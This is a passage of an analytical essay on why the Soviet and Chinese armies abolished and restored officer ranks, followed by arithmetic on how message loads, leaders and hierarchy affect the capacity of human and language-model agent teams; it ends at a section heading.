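Trotsky considered the restoration of ranks a heavier blow to the revolution than the end of the militia. He was hardly neutral, since he had built the Red Army without ranks and lost control of it to the people who were now restoring them, but his argument deserves an answer on its merits.

He first argued that the right to command comes from study, talent, character and experience, which the army has to keep judging afresh in each individual. A title, he wrote, adds nothing to these qualities. A battalion commander has the same authority over his battalion whether or not he is also a major, and the five marshals gained "neither new talents nor supplementary powers" from the title. Engineers and doctors have no ranks, he pointed out, yet society finds each of them a suitable place.

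Trotsky argued that rank had no military use, so the government must have had another purpose, which he found in Molotov's remark about raising the importance of commanders. Titles, rooms and salaries would bind the officers to the country's rulers and separate them from their own soldiers. In his view, Tukhachevsky's "stable basis" therefore helped the officers as a group but harmed the army. He believed that commanders are strengthened by their soldiers' confidence in them.

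Trotsky saw the same turn in the government's decision, at about the same time, to restore the Cossack cavalry, which had served the tsar as a police force. The Soviet Union also wanted allies against Germany, and he thought it was trying to make its army look as much like theirs as possible. He quoted the French newspaper *Le Temps*, which welcomed the decree three days later as a sign that the Soviet Union was settling down and becoming bourgeois.

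Trotsky was right that a battalion commander's authority inside his battalion comes entirely from his position. Both the Civil War and the decade of one-man command support this. The argument is much weaker for officers who are between posts, teaching, or working with units that have never seen them. Trotsky himself had relied on rank in such a case when he chose Sytin, a former general, in 1918.

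His comparison with engineers and doctors also does little to support his argument. Even without ranks, they have diplomas that they keep when they change jobs and that strangers can check. The 1935 resolution similarly describes ranks as a record of qualifications and service.

Trotsky came close to conceding this. He called the change a political one, but admitted that the government "had little freedom of choice left". He argued that an army can promote people purely on merit only if soldiers may criticise their commanders and the public can watch over the army. Stalin's Soviet Union allowed neither, so it needed a more formal way to sort its officers. Trotsky meant this as an accusation against the regime, but it also implies that ranks served a practical purpose there, as a substitute for open judgement.

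Pastukhova concludes that ranks improved commanders' motivation but also set them against each other. She notes that immediate superiors assessed officers for their first ranks, with no independent commission to check for favouritism. Many officers were unhappy with the rank they got. Voroshilov excused the mistakes by pointing out that the reform covered tens of thousands of people.

Pastukhova and Trotsky both think that politics decided who became a marshal. Trotsky attributed the choice mainly to loyalty to Stalin, and Pastukhova notes that most of the five marshals had links with the First Cavalry Army, a Civil War force close to him. Tukhachevsky's promotion is hard to explain this way, because he was not one of Stalin's allies and had quarrelled with Voroshilov for years. Pastukhova suggests that it was meant to divide him from Uborevich and Yakir, two reforming commanders who were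 made army commanders of the first rank, one step below marshal. Her evidence is that an officer named Khrulev said the two men felt insulted. He said this at a meeting in the first days of June 1937, when Tukhachevsky, Uborevich and Yakir were all under arrest and speakers had good reason to attribute petty motives to them. Uborevich and Yakir may have felt insulted, but Khrulev's statement is weak evidence of a plan to divide them from Tukhachevsky.

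The broader political motive is easier to believe. Whitewood describes the early 1930s as a time of severe crisis for the army. The government was forcing peasants into collective farms, and most soldiers were peasants. It discharged thousands of soldiers as unreliable, and the political police announced that they had uncovered a huge plot among former tsarist officers. After that, a government would want officers who owed their comfort to it. The Soviet government also wanted an army twice as large, with tanks and aircraft that many of its commanders did not understand. Raising officers' status served both purposes, and Molotov's remark fits either, so Trotsky went too far in calling it a "purely political aim".

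### The evidence for command failure

Some evidence supports the view that ranks came back because command had failed. After the manoeuvres of 1925, Tukhachevsky complained that commanders were indecisive, slow and short of initiative. He said they waited for complete intelligence before acting and could not phrase an order as an order. He found some capable commanders, but they were exceptions. Eight years later, the army's annual review praised its progress but still found poor staff work, weak cooperation between infantry, artillery and other arms, and commanders who needed to learn to read and write properly. In a speech that Trotsky quotes, Voroshilov admitted that commanders often lagged behind their men and could not answer their questions.

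*Of Horses and Men*, Alexander Hill's chapter on the army between the wars, describes similar trouble in action. The artillery was often late in supporting the infantry, and machine-gunners hid behind the soldiers they were supposed to cover. The army depended almost entirely on field telephones. But some individual soldiers showed plenty of initiative.

Of the problems in these reports, ranks could plausibly have helped with only one, that some officers were too timid to give direct orders. Ranks would not provide telephone lines or teach a battalion commander to coordinate with artillery. The army responded to the reports mostly with training. It opened courses for senior commanders in May 1925 and founded specialised academies for tanks, artillery, engineering and chemical warfare in 1932. The government restored ranks ten years after Tukhachevsky's complaints, which suggests that weak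 command was not its main reason.

In the 1920s the army's chain of command was confused in one place, at the very top. Frunze had split the powerful army Staff into three bodies, which Whitewood says left overlapping lines of authority. Tukhachevsky, who became chief of the reduced Staff, complained that he could no longer direct the army's other departments and did not even control military intelligence. The dispute was about which offices had authority over others, so the rank of marshal would not have settled it.

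The best support for the claim comes from Pastukhova, who writes that the defence commissariat's Military Council regularly reported the lack of a clear structure for managing the troops, and that the army's growth made one necessary. She also lists a clear order of subordination among the reform's aims. So ranks may well have been partly a response to confusion about who was subordinate to whom. But she describes no unit that refused orders or fell apart because its officers had no titles, and the resolution she quotes is about qualifications and authority rather than disobedience.

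The army's last great defeat, outside Warsaw, was fifteen years in the past, and in 1929 it had beaten Chinese forces in a short war over a railway in Manchuria. By 1935 the government faced the prospect of a much bigger war and was building a professional army to fight it. The return of ranks is better explained by the army outgrowing its way of keeping track of its officers, and by a government that distrusted its soldiers deciding to make its officers comfortable, than by a failure of command.

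### From the purge to shoulder boards

If the government hoped that ranks would guarantee the officers' loyalty, it soon lost that hope. In June 1937 it executed Marshal Tukhachevsky, Yakir and Uborevich on false charges of treason, and by early 1939 two more of the five marshals, Blyukher and Yegorov, were dead. The purge removed thousands of other officers. In 1937 the government also put commissars back beside the commanders, with an equal share in command. The officers had lost no battle, so the government was acting on suspicion. It let them keep their ranks but took away much of their authority, and even a colonel could need a commissar's signature on his orders.

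The next changes followed a military failure. In the winter of 1939–40 the Red Army took more than three months and suffered enormous losses to defeat Finland, a country with a small fraction of its strength. Two months after the peace, on 7 May 1940, the Presidium of the Supreme Soviet created the ranks of general that the government had avoided in 1935, with separate titles for tank troops, artillery, aviation, engineers and the quartermaster service. On 12 August the government reduced the commissars to deputies of the commanders. The timing suggests that the war in Finland influenced both decisions. The case is stronger for the second, because it settled who could give orders, while the first mostly gave senior commanders grander titles.

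Then Germany invaded in June 1941, and the Red Army suffered the worst defeats in its history. Its command had clearly failed, and the government responded by dividing command again. On 16 July, less than four weeks into the invasion, it restored the commissars. This decision is evidence against the idea that armies under pressure naturally move towards a single clear line of authority. Stalin's government feared disloyalty at least as much as confusion, and in the first weeks of the disaster it acted on its fear of disloyalty.

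The government reversed itself again on 9 October 1942, after the Germans had reached Stalingrad, and commanders no longer shared command with commissars. *Epaulettes Back on Uniforms Texts*, a collection of wartime documents from Seventeen Moments in Soviet History, includes the date. Of all the Soviet changes, this one fits the theory best. The army was in serious danger, two people shared authority over each unit, and the government gave that authority to the commander alone. Officers had by then had ranks for seven years.

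Shoulder boards, the stiff braided strips that had marked tsarist officers, returned on 6 January 1943. Von Geldern's *Epaulettes Back on Uniforms* recounts that British embassy staff were baffled to receive a huge Soviet order for gold braid shortly before the battle of Stalingrad. He sees the boards' return as part of a campaign to restore officers' morale and authority after the purges, the defeats of 1941 and years of interference by commissars. A text from the eve of the change, reprinted in Military Review's *Shoulder straps like wings*, calls the boards one of several measures "to strengthen the one-man command and discipline", but also a badge that commanders had earned in battle. Both descriptions are fair, because the government planned the change when the army was in trouble, and by the time the boards appeared, Soviet troops had surrounded the Germans at Stalingrad.

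In July 1943 the word "officer", which the Bolsheviks had dropped in 1918, became official again. A new decree divided the army into privates, sergeants, officers and generals, according to a press report in the Papers Past archive that cites *Pravda*. A lieutenant now earned 7,700 roubles a year and a private 600. Pay still depended on position as well as rank, according to another article on Lone Sentry, so a captain commanding a mortar company could earn more than one commanding an infantry company.

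Later in the war the government announced separate clubs for officers, saying that "sharp differentiation and separation" from their men was now necessary. It also gave every general and colonel an orderly, including retired ones.

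## Why did China abolish ranks in 1965 and restore them in 1988?

When the Chinese communists founded the People's Republic in 1949, their army had been fighting for twenty-two years without a rank system of its own. Until 1952 it identified its officers only by their positions, according to Mulvenon and Yang (2002), in *The People's Liberation Army as Organization*, a reference work on the PLA's structure. The party later called this a proud tradition, but Fan (2018), in *中共軍銜制(1955-1965)之研究*, a Taiwanese thesis on the PLA's first ranks, found that the communists were already thinking about introducing ranks in the 1930s and 1940s, and that poverty and constant war prevented them from doing so.

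In October 1950 this army entered the Korean War. Within about three months it had pushed American-led United Nations forces out of North Korea, and it then held a line across the middle of the peninsula until the armistice of 1953. It fought the whole war without ranks such as major or colonel. Its losses were terrible, but mostly because it was short of aircraft, trucks and radios.

The Korean War is stronger evidence than the Russian Civil War that a large army can fight without ranks, because China faced a far better equipped enemy. But many of the Chinese commanders had served together for years against the Japanese and the Nationalists and didn't need badges to recognize one another, so the war is weaker evidence about what happens when officers are strangers.

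### Grades in 1952, ranks in 1955

The PLA introduced its first formal grades in 1952, in the middle of that war. The scale had 21 steps, from deputy platoon leader up to the chairman of the Central Military Commission, the party body that runs the army. Most levels had several steps. A regiment, for example, had a leader, a deputy leader and a third leader, so the deputy stood one step above the third leader and two above a battalion leader.

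Three years later the army added ranks copied from the Soviet Union. There were fifteen, and each grade had at least one rank attached to it. Nobody ever received the highest rank, generalissimo. Ten officers became marshals and ten more became senior generals, according to the Encyclopedia of Modern China's *Command Structure of the Armed Services* (2009). Fan describes the ranks as part of a larger change, made with Soviet advice, from a revolutionary army to a regular one. The government began paying salaries and conscripting soldiers at about the same time.

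The party's leaders had never agreed on this change. Marshals Zhu De and Peng Dehuai wanted a professional army with a Western-style hierarchy, while Mao Zedong preferred an egalitarian army of peasants. In *Opinion on the Free Supply System*, a note from about 1958 to 1960, Mao (1974) also asked why China needed wages at all. He thought the old "guerrilla attitude" was still good because it had won twenty-two years of war.

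### The decision of May 1965

On 22 May 1965 the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, abolished military ranks. *China's Model Soldier*, a newspaper profile from that July, gives 1 June as the day they ended. It profiled Sun Lo-yi, a 27-year-old army cook and accountant who had been a quartermaster sergeant until 1 June. The government was holding him up as an example to 2.5 million soldiers.

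From then on, everybody in the army, navy and air force wore the same red star on the cap and plain red tabs on the collar. An officer's jacket had four pockets and a soldier's had two, and the cloth was different. A stranger could therefore tell that a man was an officer, but not whether he led a platoon or a division.

Peking Review (1965), the government's magazine for foreign readers, summarised the army newspaper's editorial on the decision. The newspaper's editors argued that ten years of experience had shown ranks conflicted with the army's tradition and with the close relations between officers and men. They expected the change to help everyone take "the position of an ordinary soldier". They also said the army had no ranks during the revolutionary wars, but did not mention the units that had borrowed Nationalist ranks.

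Like the Bolshevik decree of 1917, this was an argument about status. The editors promised a better fighting force, but they expected political education to produce it. They did not complain that ranks had slowed orders or confused anyone about who was in command.

Military doctrine also favoured abolishing ranks. According to *New Tensions in Army-Party Relations in China (1965–1966)*, the party leadership had agreed in 1958 to move away from a professional army, under the slogan "politics in command". China would continue to rely on people's war, in which the army draws a stronger invader deep into the country and wears it down with the population's help. Units in such a war expect to fight separately, under commanders their soldiers know, so they have less need for ranks that identify commanders to strangers. A Canadian government research note (IRBDC, 1991) confirms that ranks seemed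 unimportant under this doctrine.

American aircraft were bombing North Vietnam that spring, and China's leaders had to consider that the war might reach them. Their decision to abolish ranks at such a time suggests they did not think an army needed ranks to command its troops, though they may have been wrong.

Relations with the Soviet Union had also collapsed. Mao had rejected the Soviet leader Khrushchev's proposal for a unified nuclear command, and by 1965 the Chinese party regarded the Soviet leaders as traitors to communism. The issue of Peking Review that reported the end of ranks also listed a resolution calling "modern revisionism", the Chinese term for Soviet policy, the main danger to the communist movement. Soviet-style ranks were therefore an embarrassment. Fan links their abolition to the split and to faults in the rank system itself.

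Rivalries inside the army probably contributed. Peng Dehuai, the defence minister who introduced the ranks, had lost his post in 1959 after criticising Mao's economic policy. His successor, Lin Biao, made the study of Mao's writings the centre of army life and later became Mao's chosen heir. Abolishing ranks undid part of Peng's work and fitted Lin's programme, although Lin gave up his own title of marshal. Peking Review's report praises Mao's thinking but does not mention Lin, so it is good evidence of the doctrine but weak evidence of Lin's personal role. Another former marshal, He Long, publicly defended the army's "democratic tradition" in the August Peking Review.

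China abolished ranks through the normal legal steps, under a functioning government. The legislature voted in 1965, a year before the Cultural Revolution began in May 1966. Many accounts still blame the Cultural Revolution, the campaign against supposed enemies of communism that threw China into chaos. The CIA's *China* (1986), a secret report since declassified, dates the abolition to that period. *共軍軍銜制度簡介*, a short guide to Chinese ranks by the Taiwanese major 洪 (Hung), gives the year as 1965 but attributes the decision to the Cultural Revolution's leftist ideas. These accounts are right about the political mood, because the same ideas were already strong in the army by the time of the vote.

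Albania, China's closest ally in Europe, abolished its own army's ranks in 1966 and restored them only in 1991.

### The grades that remained

On paper, the army also lost its grades in 1965, when the government replaced them with its 27-step scale for civil servants. Allen lists the changes to the scales in a history of the system that also appears as a chapter in Mulvenon and Yang's book.

| From | Grades | Personal ranks |
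|---|---|---|
| 1952 | 21, the army's own | None |
| 1955 | 20, the army's own | 15 |
| 1965 | 27, from the civil service | None |
| 1972 | 23, from the civil service | None |
| 1979 | 18 | None |
| 1988 | 15, the army's own | 11, reduced to 10 in 1994 |

China abolished both ranks and military grades in 1965, but the army kept using its own grades alongside the civil servants' scale, as PLA officials later admitted in interviews. Officers took these grades seriously. Wang Hai, a fighter pilot who eventually commanded the air force, recalled in his memoirs that he skipped three grades in 1975, when he moved from running an office at air force headquarters to commanding the air force in the Guangzhou region. His old post counted as a deputy corps leader's, and his new one was a full step above corps level.

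Grades determined who outranked whom because they applied to units as well as people. Each unit had its leader's grade, so when two units with different grades met, nobody had to compare their commanders' experience or fame.

This system had two gaps. First, two regiments from different divisions had the same grade, so neither could give the other orders, and a headquarters above both had to decide. Ranks would not have helped much, since both commanders would probably have been colonels. Second, the army did not show grades on its uniforms until 2007, so an officer among strangers had to say who he was and rely on them to believe him.

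### The war with Vietnam

On 17 February 1979 China invaded northern Vietnam. Vietnam was an ally of the Soviet Union and had recently overthrown the Chinese-backed government of Cambodia. The fighting lasted four weeks. Chan, a journalist who interviewed Chinese veterans, puts the Chinese force at 300,000, with nearly 7,000 dead. *1979年2月「懲越戰爭」之研究* (張, 2024), by a Taiwanese officer, puts it at about 500,000, against about 150,000 Vietnamese, most of them militia. Both governments claimed victory. The PLA had expected to win easily but, in the CIA's words, "emerged a dubious victor".

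Many accounts attribute the return of ranks to this war. Mulvenon and Yang write that different units had serious trouble working together because it was hard to tell who was in charge. Major Hung writes that the identical red badges did not show anyone's level, which caused some confusion in command. The Encyclopedia of Modern China says only that ranks came back "following poor performance" in Vietnam.

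Huanqiu's *恢复军衔制度始末* (2010), a Chinese news site's article on the return of ranks, retells the best-known story. A column of soldiers jammed together on a narrow road, and nobody would give way. A man stepped forward, said he was a division commander and tried to restore order. The soldiers ignored him because he wore the same uniform as they did. When the old marshals and generals in Beijing heard about it, they decided that the army should have ranks again.

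Huanqiu says that this story comes from works of literature, and it does not name the commander, his division or the road. It then says that "in fact" the army wanted to become more regular and was meeting more foreign officers.

The other accounts describe no particular incident. Neither Mulvenon and Yang's book nor Major Hung gives a source for the confusion, though the book carefully footnotes much smaller points. The accounts may not be independent, since Allen wrote the relevant chapter of the book and the encyclopedia's entry lists another of his works among its sources. Allen interviewed Chinese air force officers in 1988, so he may well have heard about the problem from people who had experienced it. But the claim that soldiers could not tell who was in command rests on a few general statements and a story from fiction.

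Better evidence may exist in Chinese archives. *Deng Xiaoping and China's Decision to go to War with Vietnam* explains that researchers have few official Chinese documents on the 1979 war and depend heavily on senior officers' memoirs. A regimental report complaining that another unit refused to obey a division commander would help show that the absence of ranks disrupted command.

Even so, the story is believable. The soldiers could see from the man's four pockets that he was an officer, but not how senior he was, because any platoon leader had four pockets too. They lacked information about a stranger, and nobody in the jam was refusing an order from his own commander. An armband might have been enough to fix the problem. Growth had caused the same lack of information in the Soviet army before 1935.

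### Other reasons why the army did badly

The PLA would probably have struggled in Vietnam in 1979 even with ranks, because it had many other weaknesses. It had not fought a major war for almost thirty years, and no officer at battalion level or below had ever been in combat (Zhang 2015, *Deng Xiaoping's Long War*). The two military regions that supplied the invasion force received their orders on 9 December 1978 and had about a month to move their troops to the border.

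Those officers had also missed much of their training. During the Cultural Revolution the army closed many of its schools, and political study replaced exercises. Some instructors were killed. The party sent soldiers to run local governments, factories and farms, and units split into political factions that still disliked each other years later. According to the Hoover Institution, many commanders in Vietnam could not read a military map.

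Equipment and supply were no better. The National Interest's *In 1979, China and Vietnam Went to War (And Changed History Forever)* describes an army that lacked modern communications, advanced mostly at walking pace and could not exploit its breakthroughs. A wooden bridge over the River Bang collapsed under one of its tanks, and the rest had to ford the river under fire, where several got stuck. According to 張, the PLA also began with massed infantry attacks like those it had used in Korea, and had problems with its tactics and supplies.

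The CIA's analysts listed weaknesses that the war had exposed in equipment, training, organisation, command and control, and officers' competence. Confusion about rank could be part of "command and control", but so could bad radios and inexperienced staff. Elsewhere in the report, the analysts discussed ranks at length without connecting them with the war.

The way the PLA divided authority may also have caused confusion. A unit's military commander and political commissar were equals, and they made important decisions together in a party committee. The Encyclopedia of Modern China warns that responsibilities can be hard to divide under this system, and that troops may react slowly while a committee decides. If soldiers in Vietnam did not know who was in charge, shared command may have been one reason. Ranks would not have changed this system, and the government kept the committees when it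 restored ranks.

The PLA fought very well in Korea and badly in Vietnam in 1979, both times without ranks, so the lack of ranks cannot by itself explain the difference. Its clearest victory abroad, however, came against India in 1962, when it had ranks. The Indian army was small and badly prepared on that front, and Chinese officers had far more combat experience then than in 1979. Combat experience fits the results better than ranks do, but a comparison of only three wars with so many differences between them does not prove much.

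### Nine years to sew on a badge

The war probably put the return of ranks on the agenda, though its link to the later stages is weaker. In 1979, the year of the invasion, the army's General Political Department proposed to the Central Military Commission that ranks be restored. Fan attributes their return partly to the army's review of the war and to its growing contacts with foreign armies.

Deng Xiaoping, by then China's most powerful leader, supported the proposal in March 1980. In a speech that month, *Streamline the Army and Raise Its Combat Effectiveness*, Deng (1980) named four main problems in the army: too many people, a poor structure, weak training and weak political work. Confusion over who commanded whom was not among them. He also asked whether the army could fight, adding that he did not mean in an emergency like Vietnam, which was "easy to cope with". He had ordered that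 war and had reason to play down its failures, but he was willing to criticise the army.

In 1980 a group began drafting regulations for officers' service, including a chapter on ranks. The Central Military Commission formally decided to restore ranks in 1982, but postponed the change because it wanted to reduce and reorganise the army first. The army had too many officers, many of them too old, and an untidy structure. That year the commission disbanded the railway corps and the construction engineers, whose main work was building.

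In 1983 the commission set up a leading group under five senior officers, including Yang Dezhi, the chief of the general staff. The group's office drafted three sets of regulations, on officers' service, ranks and civilian staff. The Military Service Law of 1984 provided for ranks, but nobody received one until 1988.

The CIA noted in July 1986 that China had periodically announced the return of ranks since 1982 and had always postponed it. Its analysts believed the main obstacle was money, not ideology. Many officers, especially those about to retire, thought they deserved a higher rank than the leadership wanted to give them. Their pensions would depend on their rank, so every promotion would cost the government money for decades. The leadership would not grant these officers the ranks they wanted, but it could not force them to accept lower ones.

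A similar argument applied to officers who were staying. If the army gave them the ranks they expected, it would have more senior officers than jobs for them, and some would lack the education that Deng now demanded.

Three of the marshals of 1955 were still alive, and the first draft of the regulations included both marshals and senior generals, but many of the drafters objected. The great commanders of the civil war were dead or very old, and most officers who now led corps and divisions had made their careers in peacetime. These officers' achievements did not compare with those of the earlier marshals and senior generals. Deng, who according to Huanqiu should have become a marshal himself in 1955, ruled that nobody would rank higher than general.

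Restoring ranks was easier after the army had shrunk. In the spring of 1985 Deng announced that it would lose a million people, and Chinese officials soon indicated that at least 500,000 of them would be officers. When ranks returned, about 586,000 officers received them. If the cuts went as planned, restoring ranks before 1985 would have meant giving them to nearly twice as many officers, then paying many of those officers pensions that matched their rank.

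This is a sensible way to run a personnel reform, but a very slow way to deal with an emergency in command. Clashes with Vietnam continued through the 1980s. From 1984 the army sent units from several military regions in turn to fight for the hills around Laoshan, so soldiers who did not know one another were again serving on the same front. In October 1984 troops paraded in newly designed uniforms that still did not show rank. If commanders had been unable to control their troops because they had no rank badges, the army could have issued temporary ones while officials debated pensions.

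A long delay does not prove that there was no problem, because the army may have managed it another way at the front, or its leaders may have cared more about the budget than about the soldiers at Laoshan. But governments that fear losing control of an army can act fast, as the Soviet government did with its commissars in 1941.

### What the army got in 1988

The legislature's Standing Committee adopted the rank regulations on 1 July 1988. At the same session it approved medals for retired officers, as China Daily's *Regulations on the Military Ranks of Officers* (2016) records. The medals seem to have been a way to honour officers who would never hold the new ranks. Seventeen men became full generals on 14 September, and the new system took effect on 1 October.

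The public reasons for restoring ranks were modernisation and morale, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988). The same package promised rewards for soldiers and their families, pensions for the disabled, and a guarantee that conscripts would not lose their farmland. The army needed these inducements because China's economic reforms had created better jobs outside it. The CIA observed that anyone with a degree or a skilled trade could do much better as a civilian. The Soviet reform of 1935 had also tried to make an officer's career more attractive.

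Allen finds that visual reasons were also important, both in the 1988 reforms and in later plans to change the ranks. Chinese officers wanted foreign officers to recognise them as equals. They also wanted to know a Chinese colleague's standing and how to address him when they first met. This second reason is the best-supported part of the narrow-road story, though Allen's example is a meeting rather than a battlefield.

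Under the regulations, rank was a poor guide to who was in command. Each grade could include up to three ranks, because the army wanted to reward long service and past achievements as well as an officer's current post. An officer with a distinguished past could thus outrank his commander. In the air force's 1st Division, the 31-year-old commander became a colonel, while his older deputies became senior colonels, one rank above him. Air force officials expected to need five to ten years to correct this, mostly by waiting for the older men to retire.

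A soldier from another unit who met these officers on a narrow road and went by their shoulder boards would have obeyed the wrong man. Within the division there was no such confusion, because grade still decided who commanded. Grade also determined when officers retired and most of the differences in their status, while rank brought extra pay and a title. Curing confusion in command therefore seems unlikely to have been the government's main reason for restoring ranks, since it left command to the grades, which nobody could see.

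Titles meant even less among sergeants. A former Canadian military attaché in Beijing told the IRBDC in 1991 that the PLA's sergeants had little technical training and were given hardly any responsibility or respect. Their ranks resembled those of Canadian sergeants but did not carry the same authority.

In 2021, more than thirty years after the army restored ranks, new regulations made rank the main basis of authority and reduced grade to a supporting role. China Brief's *A New Step Forward in PLA Professionalization* explains that the old arrangement had caused confusion because an officer with a low rank and a high grade sometimes effectively outranked one with a higher rank. Chinese commentators argued that the army needed clearer relations between officers because war can move units from one command to another.

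## Why would a team without a leader break down as its load rises?

A team of equals may well be unable to cope with a heavy load, though neither army restored ranks for that reason. The argument that it cannot cope is mostly arithmetic, and it applies to anything that can handle only a limited amount at once.

People have this limit. Simon observed in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) that a person can carry on only one conversation at a time. A language model is limited by its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. *Artificial Organisations* (2026), a paper on designing teams of agents, compares this window to people's limited attention and memory, which organisation theorists have used since the 1950s to explain why firms need structure.

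### Links and levels

If all n members of a team talk to one another, each has n − 1 links. Every link joins two members, so the team has n(n − 1)/2 links. When a team grows tenfold, from 12 members to 120, its links grow more than a hundredfold, from 66 to 7,140.

Programmers know a version of this from Fred Brooks, a manager of IBM's OS/360 project, who said that adding people to a late software project makes it later. *Brooks's Law*, an entry in a dictionary of programmers' slang, explains that the gain from splitting the work grows in proportion to the number of programmers, while the effort of coordinating them grows with the square of that number.

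A tree of n members has n − 1 links, because everybody except the person at the top has one link to a superior. Twelve members need 11 links and 120 members need 119. If everyone above the bottom level has ten subordinates, two levels hold 11 people, three hold 111 and four hold 1,111. The number of levels therefore grows only as the logarithm of n, and an order from the top of the four-level tree reaches everybody in three steps.

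### When messages arrive faster than members can read them

If each member of a team of n sends every other member one message every two steps, each member receives 0.5(n − 1) messages per step. If each can read at most 20 messages per step, the team reaches that limit at 41 members.

Somewhat above this size, the backlog builds up gradually. With 60 members, each member receives 29.5 messages per step and leaves 9.5 unread. After 100 steps, each has 950 unread messages, and a new message waits more than 47 steps to be read. By then the members are acting on outdated information. One of them starts a job that another has already finished, because the message about it is still in the queue. Sorting out the duplicate takes more messages, which make the queue longer.

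A team can also reach its limit without growing. If each of twelve members sends all the others one message every two steps, each receives only 5.5 messages per step. If events speed up and everybody sends two messages per step, each member receives 22 and falls behind.

If each member could read 200 messages per step, the team could grow to 401 members. Together they would then read about 80,000 messages per step, compared with 820 in the team of 41, and someone would have to pay for that reading. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) reports extra messages of this kind in real teams of agents that divided up their own work.

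### The leader as a bottleneck and a filter

Appointing a leader does not solve the problem on its own. If the members stop writing to one another and send everything to the leader, the leader receives 0.5(n − 1) messages and reaches the limit at 41 members, as before. The other members are then idle while they wait for the leader.

Davis and Smith (1981) argued in *Negotiation as a Metaphor for Distributed Problem Solving* that if one computer directs many others working on the same problem, requests for decisions will eventually arrive faster than it can answer them. They added that if this computer fails, the whole system fails. *Communication-Efficient Digital-Twin Coordination for Heterogeneous LLM Embodied Agents over Computing Power Networks* (2026), a paper on robots controlled by language models, makes a similar criticism of central planners that must receive every robot's observations.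 It adds that such a team coordinates only as well as its central model can plan.

A leader can handle a larger team if the subordinates report less. If they pass up a tenth of their messages and deal with the rest themselves, the leader receives 0.05(n − 1) messages and can handle a team of 401 members.

*Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (Garicano, 2000) describes a common way to do this. Ordinary workers learn to solve the most frequent or easiest problems and pass the rest up to specialists. Garicano shows that this arrangement is natural when it is hard to find out who can solve a given problem. If workers could tell at once which colleague had the answer, they could ask that colleague directly. *Knowledge-based Hierarchies*, a later survey by Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, reports that early empirical work supported the main implications of such models.

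In practice nobody can supervise 400 people directly, so large organisations add layers of managers. The load on higher managers then depends heavily on what share of messages the managers below them pass up. Suppose every manager has ten subordinates, and each first-level manager receives five messages per step. If managers pass up a tenth of their messages, each sends up half a message per step, so a manager above ten of them also receives five. The load is then the same at every level, however many levels there are. If managers pass up a fifth, the load doubles with each level, from 5 to 10 to 20 to 40, and the fourth level of managers is overwhelmed. To keep the load from growing, a manager with ten subordinates can pass up at most a tenth of the messages, and one with 32 subordinates at most a thirty-second.

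Fewer managers are needed when each one supervises more people. A thousand workers need 111 managers in groups of ten, but only about 33 in groups of 32. Each first-level manager would then receive 16 messages per step, still within the limit. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026), which applies a model like Garicano's to firms where either humans or AI can fill the posts, notes that changing one manager's span affects the size of every level below. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) treats the number of workers per orchestrator as the same problem and points out that sensitive tasks may justify closer and more expensive supervision.

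### What the filter loses

In the tree with 1,000 workers and groups of ten, the workers send 500 messages per step and the person at the top reads five. This works well if those five messages contain what that person needs to know.

Suppose ten companies of soldiers each see two enemy trucks on the road, and each commander decides that two trucks are not worth reporting. Headquarters never learns that there are twenty. Each decision is reasonable, and a better commander would probably make the same one. A team in which everybody reads every report would notice the convoy, as long as the team is small enough for its members to keep up with the reading.

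Messages can also change on their way up a tree of agents. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that messages between agents drift in meaning over several exchanges, even when no single step contains an obvious error. Each extra level adds another exchange between the agent that saw something and the agent that decides how to respond.

### Does the member in the middle need authority?

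The arithmetic so far does not depend on the leader giving orders. A clerk who received the reports and circulated only the important ones would reduce the load as much as a general would. A team could arrange its messages as a tree without giving any member power over another, because the link counts depend only on who talks to whom.

Authority matters when members disagree. If each pair of members clashes in one step out of a hundred, a team of 12 has 0.66 clashes per step and a team of 120 has about 71. A leader who must settle every clash, but can settle only 20 per step, is overloaded once the team has more than 63 members. At that size, each member is involved in only about 0.6 clashes per step. Even if members settle clashes themselves and each side has to read ten messages to do so, each member reads only about six messages per step, which is easily manageable.

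A leader who judges every dispute can run out of capacity before the members do. A ruling does end the dispute, whereas two agents that disagree about whether to subtract a discount before tax can go on disagreeing indefinitely. But a rule fixed in advance, such as that whoever started first wins, also ends disputes, without putting anyone in charge. The argument for a leader is strongest when disputes are too varied for such a rule but few enough for one leader to judge.

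### Teams that rarely need to talk

A flat team can avoid overload by having each member read messages from only a few others. A member with eight neighbours receives four messages per step, whether the team has 12 members or 12,000.

| Who receives the messages | Load on the busiest member per step | Largest team |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.5(n − 1) | 41 |
| A leader, who receives everything | 0.5(n − 1) | 41 |
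| A leader, who receives a tenth | 0.05(n − 1) | 401 |
| Eight neighbours | 4 | No limit from load |

This works only if the eight neighbours know most of what a member needs to know. Simon called systems for which something like this is true nearly decomposable. His example is a well-insulated building with thick walls between the rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles inside each room. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those in the same room even out within hours, while the rooms take days. Each room therefore behaves almost independently in the short run and depends on the others only in aggregate in the long run, so one thermometer per room is enough.

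An organisation is nearly decomposable if people mostly deal with their own department and need only totals or results from the rest. The agents building the online checkout could work this way if they agreed before starting whether to apply the discount or the tax first. After that, they would only have to share the final price.

When Simon argued that complex systems are usually hierarchic, he meant that they are made of parts within parts, and he explicitly included systems in which no part is subordinate to another. His argument is therefore not a case for bosses, though people sometimes cite it as one. In his best-known illustration, two watchmakers build watches of 1,000 parts while customers keep phoning. Tempus's unfinished watches fall to pieces whenever he puts one down. Hora first builds stable pieces of ten parts and then joins them, so he loses little work with each call. With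 one interruption per hundred parts, Simon estimated that Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long per watch, though an exact calculation gives roughly half that. Hora has no supervisor, and he copes with the calls because of how he divided the work.

The Chinese doctrine of people's war relied on a similar division of work, since units that fight separately have less to tell one another. But somebody has to divide the work first. Davis and Smith point out that a team with no map of how its subproblems affect one another may overlook important interactions. Its members may compete for a resource, repeat a job or undo each other's results. The rural districts that kept their rifles in 1918 had this problem.

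Talking only to neighbours also makes news travel slowly. If 12,000 members stand in a ring and each talks to the nearest four on each side, a message needs 1,500 steps to reach the far side. A tree in which each member above the bottom level has ten others directly below holds 11,111 members in five levels, and a message between any two takes at most eight steps. A flat team of this kind can therefore be very large and still be badly suited to an emergency that concerns everybody.

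### Adding shortcuts to a tree

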